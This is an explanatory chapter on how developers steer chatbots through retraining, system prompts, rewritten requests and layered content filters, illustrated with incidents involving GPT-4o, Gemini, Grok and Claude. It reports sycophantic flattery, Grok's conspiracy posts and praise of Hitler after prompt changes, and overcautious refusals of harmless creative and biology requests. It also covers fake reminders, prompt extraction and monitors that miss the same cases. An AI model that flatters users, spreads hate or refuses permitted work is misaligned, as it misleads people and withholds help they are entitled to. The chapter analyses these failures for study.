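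Post-training changes the probabilities of a model's answers, and even a small probability of failure matters at a large scale. If a model fails on one sensitive request in 1,000 and receives a million of them a day, it fails 1,000 times a day. A user can also keep trying. With a 1% chance of failure on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 63%. One of OpenAI's tests for Astra counts a success only if the model withstands every attempt in a series.

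Real attempts are not independent, as the repeated failures of Claude and ChatGPT show. A prompt that causes a failure once will often do so again, and much of the uncertainty is therefore about which wordings cause failures. The two fireworks requests differed only in tone. Slang, misspellings and translations likewise lowered refusal rates in Mittal's audit.

Annotators' examples cover languages unevenly. InstructGPT's training prompts, for example, were mostly in English. The model could sometimes follow instructions in other languages, but that doesn't guarantee it applied the same norms in them. Developers therefore have to test each language separately, ideally with people who know its insults.

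In a long conversation, a model that judges each message well can still miss that a user intends to hurt someone, because the intent may not be clear from any single message. Astra improved on tests of such conversations, but OpenAI also gives it safety information from outside the current conversation.

Retraining also takes time. After Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 got worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic mostly addressed the problem by changing the Claude app's system prompt, and left the training fix to future models. OpenAI likewise added a safeguard outside GPT-5.5 Instant to stop the model's graphic erotic content from reaching users, according to the model's card.

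If a model's weights are public, its refusals may not last, because further training can remove them, deliberately or by accident. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, even if it replaces the model on its own servers.

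## Instructions added when the model runs

An operator who can't wait for retraining can change the text that the model reads. The system prompt comes before the answer, so it affects the probability of every word in it:

p(next word | system prompt, request, answer so far)

If the operator adds "Be respectful", the weights stay the same but insults become less likely, as in the tests of InstructGPT.

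### System prompts and rewritten requests

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, is the system prompt for one of the models in the Claude app. Anthropic tells Claude to decline a request only if helping would create a specific risk of serious harm, not because the request is merely edgy. It also tells Claude to be wary of humour based on stereotypes, including those of majority groups. If a user asks for a joke about Catholics' habits, which the religious policy drafted earlier would allow, both instructions apply and the model has to weigh one against the other.

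Operators can also have software alter each request before the model receives it. In an image generator, the software might turn "a doctor" into "a doctor, a woman from India", so that repeated requests don't always produce white men. The user may never see the new wording. Anthropic makes a milder change by sending Claude reminders when a classifier detects a sensitive subject. In long conversations, it also appends a reminder of the original instructions to the user's message.

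Engineers can automatically add a reminder to only the requests that need it, whereas a system prompt affects every request. But users can type fake reminders into their own messages. Anthropic therefore tells Claude that Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen restrictions, which gives Claude a reason to distrust any that do.

### The fastest remedy

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. It edited the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began switching users back to the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

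The system prompt may have contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes an instruction in the old version to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. An OpenAI employee initially blamed the prompt, but the company's later account attributes the flattery mainly to training, where a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept it in check. In that case, editing the prompt did not fix the main cause, and OpenAI still had to replace the model.

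A prompt edit also affects only the products that use the prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that updates for the Claude apps do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. When Anthropic used the app's system prompt to improve conversations about suicide, those companies' users did not automatically benefit.

### Why one line can have large effects

Whoever writes an instruction usually has a few situations in mind, but the model applies it in every conversation. Instructions also interact, so one that works well alone can cause problems alongside others.

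Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from April 2026. The newest model in Claude Code, a tool that writes software, was wordy, so Anthropic added two sentences to the system prompt. They limited text between steps to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests before the release showed no harm. Afterward, engineers ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the limits four days after releasing them.

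Limiting the length of a model's responses can unexpectedly make it worse at coding. The effects of instructions on social norms can be just as hard to predict, and they are harder to test because social norms don't have right answers the way coding tests do. In the recreation of X's "Explain this post" feature described earlier, a single line about "mainstream narratives" accounted for most of Grok's bias on abortion.

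### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated pictures of people. Users soon found that it drew historical figures with the wrong ethnicity, including Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google switched the feature off about three weeks after the launch.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to avoid the failures of earlier image generators. Google also wanted the feature to work for users worldwide, so a request for football players should show a range of people.

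Raghavan identified two errors. The tuning did not account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, such as requests with a particular historical setting. The model also became much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Google said a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

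The first error came from applying a default to every case. Showing a range of people is a reasonable default when the user doesn't specify who should appear, but it shouldn't apply when the request or its historical setting determines who belongs in the picture. The second error was blocking requests that should have been allowed, and Raghavan didn't explain why this got worse.

Google also did not say what its "tuning" involved. Further training, a system prompt or rewritten requests could each have produced the false pictures, so the case is better evidence about badly specified instructions than about any particular method of giving them.

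### Grok's political outbursts

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers in South Africa, in unrelated conversations. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in one of these conversations the user had asked about a picture of a dog.

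According to xAI's explanation, published by VentureBeat, somebody had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI restored the old prompt and promised to stop employees from changing prompts without review, to have a team monitor Grok's answers day and night, and to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

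xAI did not name the person responsible or disclose the wording. Grok told some users that it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as real, but models are unreliable witnesses about their own prompts.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had added a line to its public prompt telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. xAI's own account blames a different change. According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 pm on 7 July accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. xAI's engineers used ablations to find the lines responsible, which told Grok to:

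- "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people who are politically correct;
- reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering;
- reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

xAI concluded that these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. The instruction about tone probably works well below a friendly post. Below a Nazi's post, it asks for more of the same. ChatGPT's old prompt contained a similar instruction, and in both products the result was a model that agreed too readily with whoever was talking to it.

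The old instructions were active for 16 hours. xAI then removed them, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

The ablations are good evidence that the three lines triggered the posts, but not that the underlying model was sound. A better-trained model might have followed the same lines without praising Hitler. In a 12 July post quoted by Maginative, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, and he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

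### Treating a prompt change as a release

These failures suggest that a company should handle a new line in a prompt as carefully as a new version of its software.

xAI already had a review process in May, and one person got around it. The software that puts a prompt into use should therefore reject any change that a second person hasn't approved. The July failure calls for something more, because the harmful lines arrived through a change to other code. A reviewer who saw only the new code could easily have missed them. Reviewers need to compare the complete text that the model will receive before and after each change.

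Before releasing a new prompt, engineers can run it on a fixed set of requests and compare the answers with the old prompt's. For Gemini, the set should have included requests for images of people the user doesn't describe, people the user does describe, and people in historical settings. For Grok, it should have included everyday questions unrelated to politics and threads that already contained abuse.

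A fixed test set can reveal only the problems it was designed to check for. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged flattery, but the company had no test for it when it decided to release the April 2025 update. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a change spoils one answer in 1,000, a test of 500 random requests has a 61% chance of missing the problem (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

Gradual rollout makes up for some of this. If a product receives 10 million requests a day and 1% of its users get the new prompt, the same fault will spoil about 100 answers on the first day, but somebody has to look for them. OpenAI tried its update on a small number of users, who seemed to like the flattering model. Some of its expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It has since called this the wrong decision.

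If a fault still gets through, the operator should restore the last good version before investigating. xAI noticed Grok's posts on the morning of 8 July. By its own timeline, the instructions stayed active until about 3 pm while it looked for the cause.

Most large developers have announced some of these practices, usually after a scandal. The publication column below is based on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers the period up to early June.

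| Company | Publishes system prompts | Announced changes to testing and release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for the Claude apps | Broad tests and ablations for prompt changes to Claude Code, better review tools, gradual rollout of riskier changes (2026) |
| xAI | Yes, but not kept up to date | Compulsory review of prompt changes, constant monitoring (2025) |
| OpenAI | No | Behaviour problems can block a launch, tests for flattery, optional early trials by users (2025) |
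| Google | No | Better launch processes, more testing, including deliberate attempts to provoke failures (2024) |

All four entries in the last column are what the companies themselves said they would do. Google's entry comes from a note to staff by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported by Michigan Public (2024). Anthropic's commitments are the only ones from 2026. They followed complaints about coding quality, so they don't show that Anthropic tests every change to the Claude app for offensive answers.

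### Hidden instructions and the owner's views

A more basic objection is that system prompts give a company's owner too much power. One sentence in a prompt can change what millions of people read, and those readers may have no way of knowing it exists.

The clearest example is Grok, which in February 2025 briefly had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. The instruction in May concerned a subject on which Musk had promoted similar claims. There is no public proof that he ordered either change, but the objection holds even if he didn't, because an owner could openly make the kind of change that an employee made without permission.

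Babuschkin answered that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what the company asked of Grok. Publishing prompts does make some instructions easy to check. Anthropic publishes dated versions, and Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared two of them line by line. The newer one has a long section against reproducing lyrics, which appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. The section also covers lines that a user pastes in one at a time and describes as their own song. Claude could therefore refuse a real songwriter's request, and anyone who reads the prompt can point this out.

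Few AI companies publish their system prompts. In Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic and xAI did, out of eight companies. The 2026 index added Mistral, which doesn't publish its prompts either, and found no change among the others, which include Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Unpublished prompts may not stay secret for long, since outsiders extracted both versions of ChatGPT's prompt within days of the flattery scandal.

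Publication also works only if the published text is complete and current. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the three lines xAI blamed in July 2025 was missing from its published history. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and Willison suggested automating the updates. In September 2026, the company's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, showed updates to other projects that week but none to the prompts since 18 November 2025. The Future of Life Institute dates the last update to December 2025, but either date leaves many months without a published update.

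Anthropic's record is better but has gaps. It doesn't publish the full prompts for Claude Code, and the app prompts it does publish leave out descriptions of the tools Claude can use. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks companies to include the system prompt in a report on each model. OpenAI and Google have signed the code, so regulators may be able to read prompts that the public can't.

Even a prompt published in full shows only one of the ways a developer steers a model. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training could have caused this without changing any published instruction.

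Publishing the prompt therefore partly addresses the objection. It takes a company little effort and exposes crude interference, provided that the published text updates automatically with the product. Outsiders also need to test the model's answers, for instance by asking the same questions about politicians from opposing parties every week. These tests can detect a shift whatever its cause, and a dated prompt history then helps show whether an instruction was responsible.

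## Filters on requests and outputs, and their errors

A system prompt only works if the model follows it. A filter is a separate program, so it can block a slur that the model wrote despite its training and instructions. It can also mistakenly block a history text that quotes the slur.

### How a filter reaches a decision

Most filters work in four steps:

1. The system passes a text or image to the filter. This may be the user's request, the model's output or both.
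2. The filter computes a score for each category, such as 0.82 for hate and 0.03 for sexual content.
3. It compares each score with the threshold for that category.
4. If a score passes the threshold, the system blocks the content, warns the user, has the model rewrite its answer or sends the case to a person.

If a filter gives a teacher's worksheet about a Nazi leaflet a hate score of 0.82, it will block the worksheet at a threshold of 0.7 and allow it at 0.9.

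A filter that reads only the output can miss an offence that depends on the request. The reply "Yes, all of them" is harmless by itself but demeaning if the user asked whether Hindus are stupid. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at Anthropic that reads the request and the reply together, and checks the reply in batches as the model generates it. It took about 50% more computation to run than the older pair of filters, which read requests and replies separately.

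A filter can also use the model's own activations, which the system has already computed. A linear probe, the simplest filter of this kind, estimates the probability that an exchange is harmful as

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current word, and W and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. As in a reward model, σ turns any number into a probability. A single odd word can produce a high score, so Cunningham and colleagues train the probe on an average over the most recent words. For example, if one word in ten gives W · ψ + b = 4 and the other nine give −3, that word alone would produce a probability of 98%, but the average of −2.3 produces 9%.

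To set a threshold, developers can run the filter on a large collection of ordinary conversations and pick the score that only a small share of them exceed. Cunningham and colleagues set this share at 0.1% in several of their tests. Their filters screen for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so their error rates do not apply to filters for hate or sexual content, where the boundary is much less clear.

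### Fixed categories or a written policy

Developers usually train a filter on thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a filter never receives the policy and has to infer it from the labels. The filter is fast and cheap to run, but if the policy changes, the developer has to relabel examples and retrain it.

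Operators can adjust some of these filters, within limits. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes one that lets an operator choose the categories and the threshold for each request, so a children's app and a tool for crime writers could both use it. But the operator can't redefine a category, for example to allow mockery of bishops but not of Catholics.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, take a written policy and a piece of content as input, reason about how the policy applies and give a verdict. An operator can change the policy by editing the text. Developers can read the reasoning, which helps them find ambiguous clauses in the policy. But OpenAI acknowledges that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing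 power.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes an OpenAI test that counted an answer as correct only if it was right under several policies at once. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. *SafePro* (2026), which tested filters on unsafe instructions for professional work, found that the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model did much better than Qwen3Guard, a filter with fixed categories. General-purpose models simply prompted to judge the instructions did better still.

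Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of filters that read a policy, in *SafePyramid*. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and asked each filter to list every rule that the conversation broke. The first policy had about 16 separate rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29. The third expressed a similar set of rules through invented concepts, so that a model couldn't rely on prior knowledge about safety. The table shows how often a filter's list was exactly right.

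| Filter | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate accuracy on individual rules, because one mistake makes the whole list wrong. A filter that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get the full list right only 52% of the time. GPT-5.5's fall from 54.0% to 35.3% is about what the larger number of rules alone would cause. The same reasoning predicts a score of about 18% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, far above the actual 2.0%, so exceptions do seem to cause extra errors when the model is given the whole policy.

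Checking one rule at a time solves much of this problem, but someone must first work out which exceptions belong to which rule, and the filter then runs about 29 times per conversation instead of once. The labels may also contain errors. Language models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the right answers, and human experts agreed with those answers in just over 90% of the cases they reviewed.

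Zhang and colleagues found that models often matched keywords without checking who was speaking. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had attributed to someone else, or had denied, as the chatbot's own view. Models also applied exceptions too readily because of a single phrase. These mistakes matter for the religious policy drafted earlier, which allows demeaning quotations that come with a source and a critical explanation. A filter that ignores who is speaking would block the teacher's worksheet, and one that applies exceptions too readily might let through a page of slogans because it contained the word "history".

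Image filters have a similar weakness. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests them on the same picture under policies that call for different decisions. One specialised filter scored 62.5 on one set of policies but 39.5 on another with different definitions.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

A filter that seems accurate can be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Suppose a system receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 break the policy, and its filter blocks 95% of those and 1% of the others. It would block 9,500 requests that break the policy and 99,900 that don't, so about 91% of the requests it blocks would be blocked by mistake.

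| | Break the policy | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Blocked | 9,500 | 99,900 |
| Let through | 500 | 9,890,100 |

Only 9,500 of the 109,400 blocks are correct, or about 9%. There are 999 innocent requests for every one that breaks the policy, so even a low false alarm rate produces many more wrong blocks than correct ones. If one request in ten broke the policy, 91% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. Test sets often contain a large share of harmful prompts, so a filter can look far more precise in testing than it is in use.

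An operator could send the flagged requests to human reviewers instead of blocking them. At 30 seconds each, reviewing 109,400 requests a day would take about 912 hours, or 114 reviewers working eight-hour days.

### Cheap filters first

Another solution is to check the flagged requests with a better filter that uses more computation. Engineers call this a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by researchers at Google, traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in pictures, in which a quick test ruled out most of the candidates.

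Suppose the expensive filter confirms 95% of the flagged requests that break the policy and only 5% of the innocent ones. The system then blocks 9,025 requests that break the policy and 4,995 innocent ones, so about 64% of its blocks are right. The reviewers' work falls to about 117 hours. But the system now misses 975 violations instead of 500, because it blocks only requests that fail both checks.

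*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI tools that look for security flaws, gives a general formula for the share of correct blocks:

share correct = ΩΛ₁Λ₂ / (1 + ΩΛ₁Λ₂)

Ω is the number of violations per innocent request, here 1/999. Each Λ is a filter's catch rate divided by its false alarm rate, which is 95 for the cheap filter and 19 for the expensive one. Multiplying all three gives odds of about 1.81, which is a probability of 1.81 / 2.81, or 64%.

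Cascades also save money. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the cheap filter cost a third as much as the expensive one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The system therefore cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the expensive filter on every exchange. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the cheap filter because that filter doesn't refuse anything itself.

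Their final version uses a linear probe as a lightweight first filter, then checks the cases it passes on with a probe and a separate classifier combined. It needed one-fortieth of the computation of their original filter for whole exchanges. When they ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an older system. At those rates, 10 million requests would lead to 5,000 blocks instead of 38,000. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1%, according to *Exstill* (2026), while the older system added 23.7%.

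OpenAI uses the same idea for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers find content on these subjects, and a reasoning model then reviews it against a detailed policy. OpenAI sometimes runs the reasoning model in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait and the system can still step in later. This is a reasonable compromise for a long conversation, but a person may read the offensive sentence before the filter reacts.

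Cascades differ in which inputs they send on for a second check. *KidsNanny* (2026), a filter meant to protect children, first checks every image, which takes 11.7 milliseconds. It sends an image for closer study if it looks unsafe or ambiguous, or if it contains any text, since the offensive part of a meme is often the caption. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a cascade that rechecks only inputs whose scores are close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15 and a margin of 0.05, it rechecks scores from 0.10 to 0.20 and accepts the first filter's decision on the rest. This saves more computation, but it leaves the first filter's confident mistakes unchecked, such as a very high hate score for a sentence that only mentions Muslims.

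### When filters make the same mistakes

The 64% figure assumes that the two filters make mistakes independently. They rarely do, because both may have learned from similar examples that words such as "Muslim" or "gay" often appear in abuse. If one filter wrongly flags an innocent sentence, the other is then more likely than usual to flag it too.

Suppose that the expensive filter repeats the cheap filter's mistake on a fifth of the innocent requests it receives, and judges the rest as before. The system then blocks 23,976 innocent requests instead of 4,995, and only 27% of its blocks are right. If the expensive filter repeats half of the mistakes, the share falls to 15%, and if it repeats all of them, the system is no more accurate than the cheap filter alone. *Agentic Security* warns that repeated mistakes are likely when both filters come from the same family of models and differ only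 in their prompts.

Filters that use different information should be less likely to miss the same requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on the model's activations and a separate text classifier worked better together than either did alone. But *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that both kinds of filter mostly catch harmful requests the model would have refused anyway, and that most pairs of filters miss the same requests more often than chance would predict.

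This overlap makes a filter less useful than one would expect from its catch rate. Suppose the model refuses 9,000 of the 10,000 requests that break the policy and answers the other 1,000. If the filter's errors were independent of the model's, a filter with a 95% catch rate would let through 50 harmful answers. But if the filter catches 97% of the requests the model refuses and 77% of those it answers, its overall catch rate is still 95%, and it lets through 230. Developers should therefore measure a filter's catch rate on the requests their own model would answer, and repeat the measurement whenever they change the model.

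### Testing for both errors

An operator can estimate false alarms by having people read a sample of blocked requests. Misses are harder to find. In the example above, the filter let through 9.9 million requests, of which 500 were violations, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain at least one violation only about 40% of the time. Developers therefore rely on test sets for which people have already decided the right response.

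The classic tests for over-blocking use harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest, from 2023, pairs harmless prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program, with similar harmful ones. OR-Bench, from 2024, contains far more borderline prompts that a cautious model might mistake for harmful ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models on prompts from ten public collections and found that they made almost no errors on the classic tests for needless refusal, so these tests are now of little use.

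MLCommons's AILuminate measures under-blocking by testing how systems respond to prompts in its hazard categories. A system can get a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful prompts by refusing everything, or on one that contains only harmless prompts by answering everything. A developer therefore needs both kinds of test and should report the results side by side.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) did this for 21 models with public weights. The table shows some of their results on OR-Bench. They tested the models without separate filters, but the same two measurements work for a filter.

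| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two error rates had almost no correlation (−0.03), so a model's refusal rate for harmless prompts is a poor predictor of how safe it is. Airavata, a model built for India, had high rates of both errors, while Qwen had low rates of both. However, moving the threshold of a single filter lowers one error rate and raises the other.

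The under-blocking figures are less reliable than the over-blocking ones. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, and their verdicts largely matched on needless refusals but differed a lot on which answers were harmful. One XSTest prompt is a request for reasons why pregnant women should have their partners make decisions for them. DeepSeek-R1 7B wrote about emotional support and insight, and Al Hasan and Biswas count this answer as unsafe. Many people would agree, but others would call it a poor answer to a question about a view that some couples hold. A test set records a single right answer despite such disagreements, just as a majority vote among annotators does.

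Newer tests measure errors that older ones can't detect. *SafePyramid* adapts its ten subject areas from AILuminate but varies the policy, so a filter has to apply the rules it is given. *AOR-Bench* (2026) gives models that accept audio spoken requests that seem harmful but are not. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. All the models refused less often when they also received a written description of the context, which suggests that they had trouble inferring it from audio alone. A model that rarely refuses harmless written requests may therefore still refuse many spoken ones.

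### Harmless requests that current systems block

Over-blocking also affects ordinary creative work. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested AI tools on tasks in interactive story design, such as writing dialogue, inventing puzzles and drawing maps. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four prompts, including two for puzzles and one for a system of game rules, because its safeguards had labelled them "violative cyber content". The researchers got the same label when they tried again.

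The hospital map at least touches on a sensitive subject, since a game about escaping from a psychiatric ward could demean patients. The four refusals by Fable 5 are harder to explain, because the requests had nothing to do with hacking. They also show why a benchmark made of trick questions isn't enough, since someone writing harmless prompts that look dangerous would be unlikely to think of a puzzle for a story. The benchmark on which Fable 5 refused these requests was not designed to measure refusals, so it doesn't show how common they are. Fable 5 still came second among all the models for the quality of its work.

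Fable 5's filters also show how much measured over-blocking depends on what one counts. When a filter blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to a weaker Claude model. Anthropic calls this a "fallback". At the June 2026 launch, Anthropic announced that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback (Interconnects, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*). Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its test tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions (*Claude's Benchmark Problems*).

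All three figures can be true at once. Most people rarely ask about viruses or software flaws, so they hardly notice the filters, while a biologist runs into them all day. An average over all users is a poor guide to how a filter affects the group it affects most.

### Uneven errors across groups and languages

The people most affected by filters on offensive content are often those the filters are supposed to protect. In tests by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. The older Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. Zo made much the same mistake in 2016 when it reacted to the word "Muslim".

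Comparing groups fairly takes some care. Suppose a model refuses 5% of harmless prompts and 95% of harmful ones, whichever group they concern. If 40% of the test prompts about group A are harmful and 60% of those about group B, the model will refuse 41% of prompts about A and 59% of those about B. This looks like bias but comes only from the choice of prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for it by giving every group the same mix of harmless and harmful prompts:

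adjusted refusal rate = Σ P(refusal | group, type) · P(type)

Here "type" is harmless or harmful, and P(type) is that type's share of the whole test. In the example, the adjusted rate is the same for both groups. In the actual data, the correction changed the refusal rates by at most about 2 percentage points.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. This may be true, but the clearest figure comes from one weak model, Airavata, which gave unsafe answers to 9% of prompts about mental disability. The reported rates of unsafe answers for Llama 3.1 8B ranged only from 0.04% to 0.20%, and the highest rate was for women.

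There is less evidence on how filters' errors differ between languages, partly because most tests are in English. Koenitz and colleagues cite a review that lists bias towards English as a recurring fault of AI benchmarks. The blocklist used to filter C4 removed text in African American English far more often than text in White-aligned English, which suggests that filters can make more errors on one variety of a language than on another.

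A filter with a single threshold can have different false alarm rates in different languages, and the overall rate can hide this. Suppose that 9 million innocent requests are in English, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and 1 million are in Hindi, with a rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 1%, which looks acceptable, but an innocent request in Hindi is 11 times as likely to be blocked as one in English. The developer can only discover this by measuring each language separately, with test prompts written by people who speak it. It can then set a separate threshold for each language, though this may let through more abuse in Hindi until the filter itself improves.

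### Where to set the threshold

An operator can reduce misses by lowering the threshold, but each further reduction costs more than the last. The following figures are invented, for a filter on the same 10 million requests:

| Threshold | Violations stopped | Innocent requests stopped | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 9,990 | 44% |
| Medium | 9,500 | 99,900 | 9% |
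| Low | 9,900 | 499,500 | 2% |

Moving from high to medium stops 60 innocent requests for each additional violation. Moving from medium to low stops 999.

Whether that is worth it depends on the harm that each error does. Suppose that a filter's score p is the true probability that a request breaks the policy, that blocking an innocent request does harm F and that missing a violation does harm M. Blocking then does less harm on average when

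p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 9 times as bad as a needless block, the threshold should be 0.1. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.001, and the system will block many requests that are almost certainly innocent.

Anthropic defends its filters for Fable 5 with this kind of argument. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless as a "safety margin", which is much larger than for any earlier model. A miss could help someone attack a computer network or develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the launch for everyone by weeks or months. When a request is blocked, the user still gets an answer from a weaker model, which Anthropic considers far better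 than a refusal. This milder consequence means a smaller F in the formula, which justifies a lower threshold.

One objection is that the extra blocking may prevent little harm. On 12 June 2026, the US government restricted exports of Fable 5 after a report of a weakness in its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a stricter filter, which also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Yet according to Anthropic, the reported behaviour was routine defensive work that several less capable models could also do. If people can get the same help elsewhere, a missed request does less harm, and the stricter filter flags more of programmers' harmless requests while protecting few other people.

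Another objection is that a developer may treat a badly designed filter as a necessary trade-off. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the filter. Fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful content, but gives no figure for misses. If that is right, safety did not require blocking most of those questions, and people asking about their lab results had been blocked because the rules were not yet carefully written.

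Stapleton, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Seeing Seeds Beyond Weeds* that content is harmful only to particular people in particular situations, so a general filter always stops some good uses along with the bad. They wanted a chatbot to play a person with suicidal thoughts so that volunteers could practise supporting someone in crisis, but ChatGPT at first avoided the subject or gave vague answers. The lead author, who lives with suicidal thoughts, saw this as excluding a suicidal person from designing something to help others. The researchers think developers tend to treat marginalised people as needing protection and forget that they may also want to use the tool.

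They suggest that companies could license versions of a model with different filters, such as one that can discuss suicide in detail for training. This would help organisations whose credentials a company can check. Anthropic has since started a programme that gives verified life scientists access to models with looser biology filters. Licensing works less well for satirists and novelists, who have no credentials to show, and a person in crisis could ask for the training version. The general filter's threshold still matters for these users.

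People also need to know when a filter has acted. A user who gets a worse answer without explanation can't appeal, and the developer doesn't receive the complaints that would reveal its mistakes. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards against requests to help develop advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic made them visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned of more false alarms while it refined the filters.

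A wide safety margin is most justified for weapons, where one miss could kill many people. That reasoning does not apply to most offensive content. If a filter misses a joke about Hindus' habits, the harm is limited, and blocking hundreds of innocent conversations about Hinduism to catch that joke probably does more harm. For the religious policy, an operator could set a low blocking threshold for calls to violence and a much higher one for slurs, and leave mockery of beliefs and leaders unfiltered.

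The two errors also affect different people. A needless block affects the user, who can complain or switch to a competitor, so the company has a commercial reason to listen. A miss may harm someone who has never used the system, such as the target of an abusive message that a chatbot helped to write, and that person has to rely on the press, the courts or a regulator. A company that sets its thresholds by counting complaints will therefore tend to undercount misses until there is a scandal, and then overreact to them.

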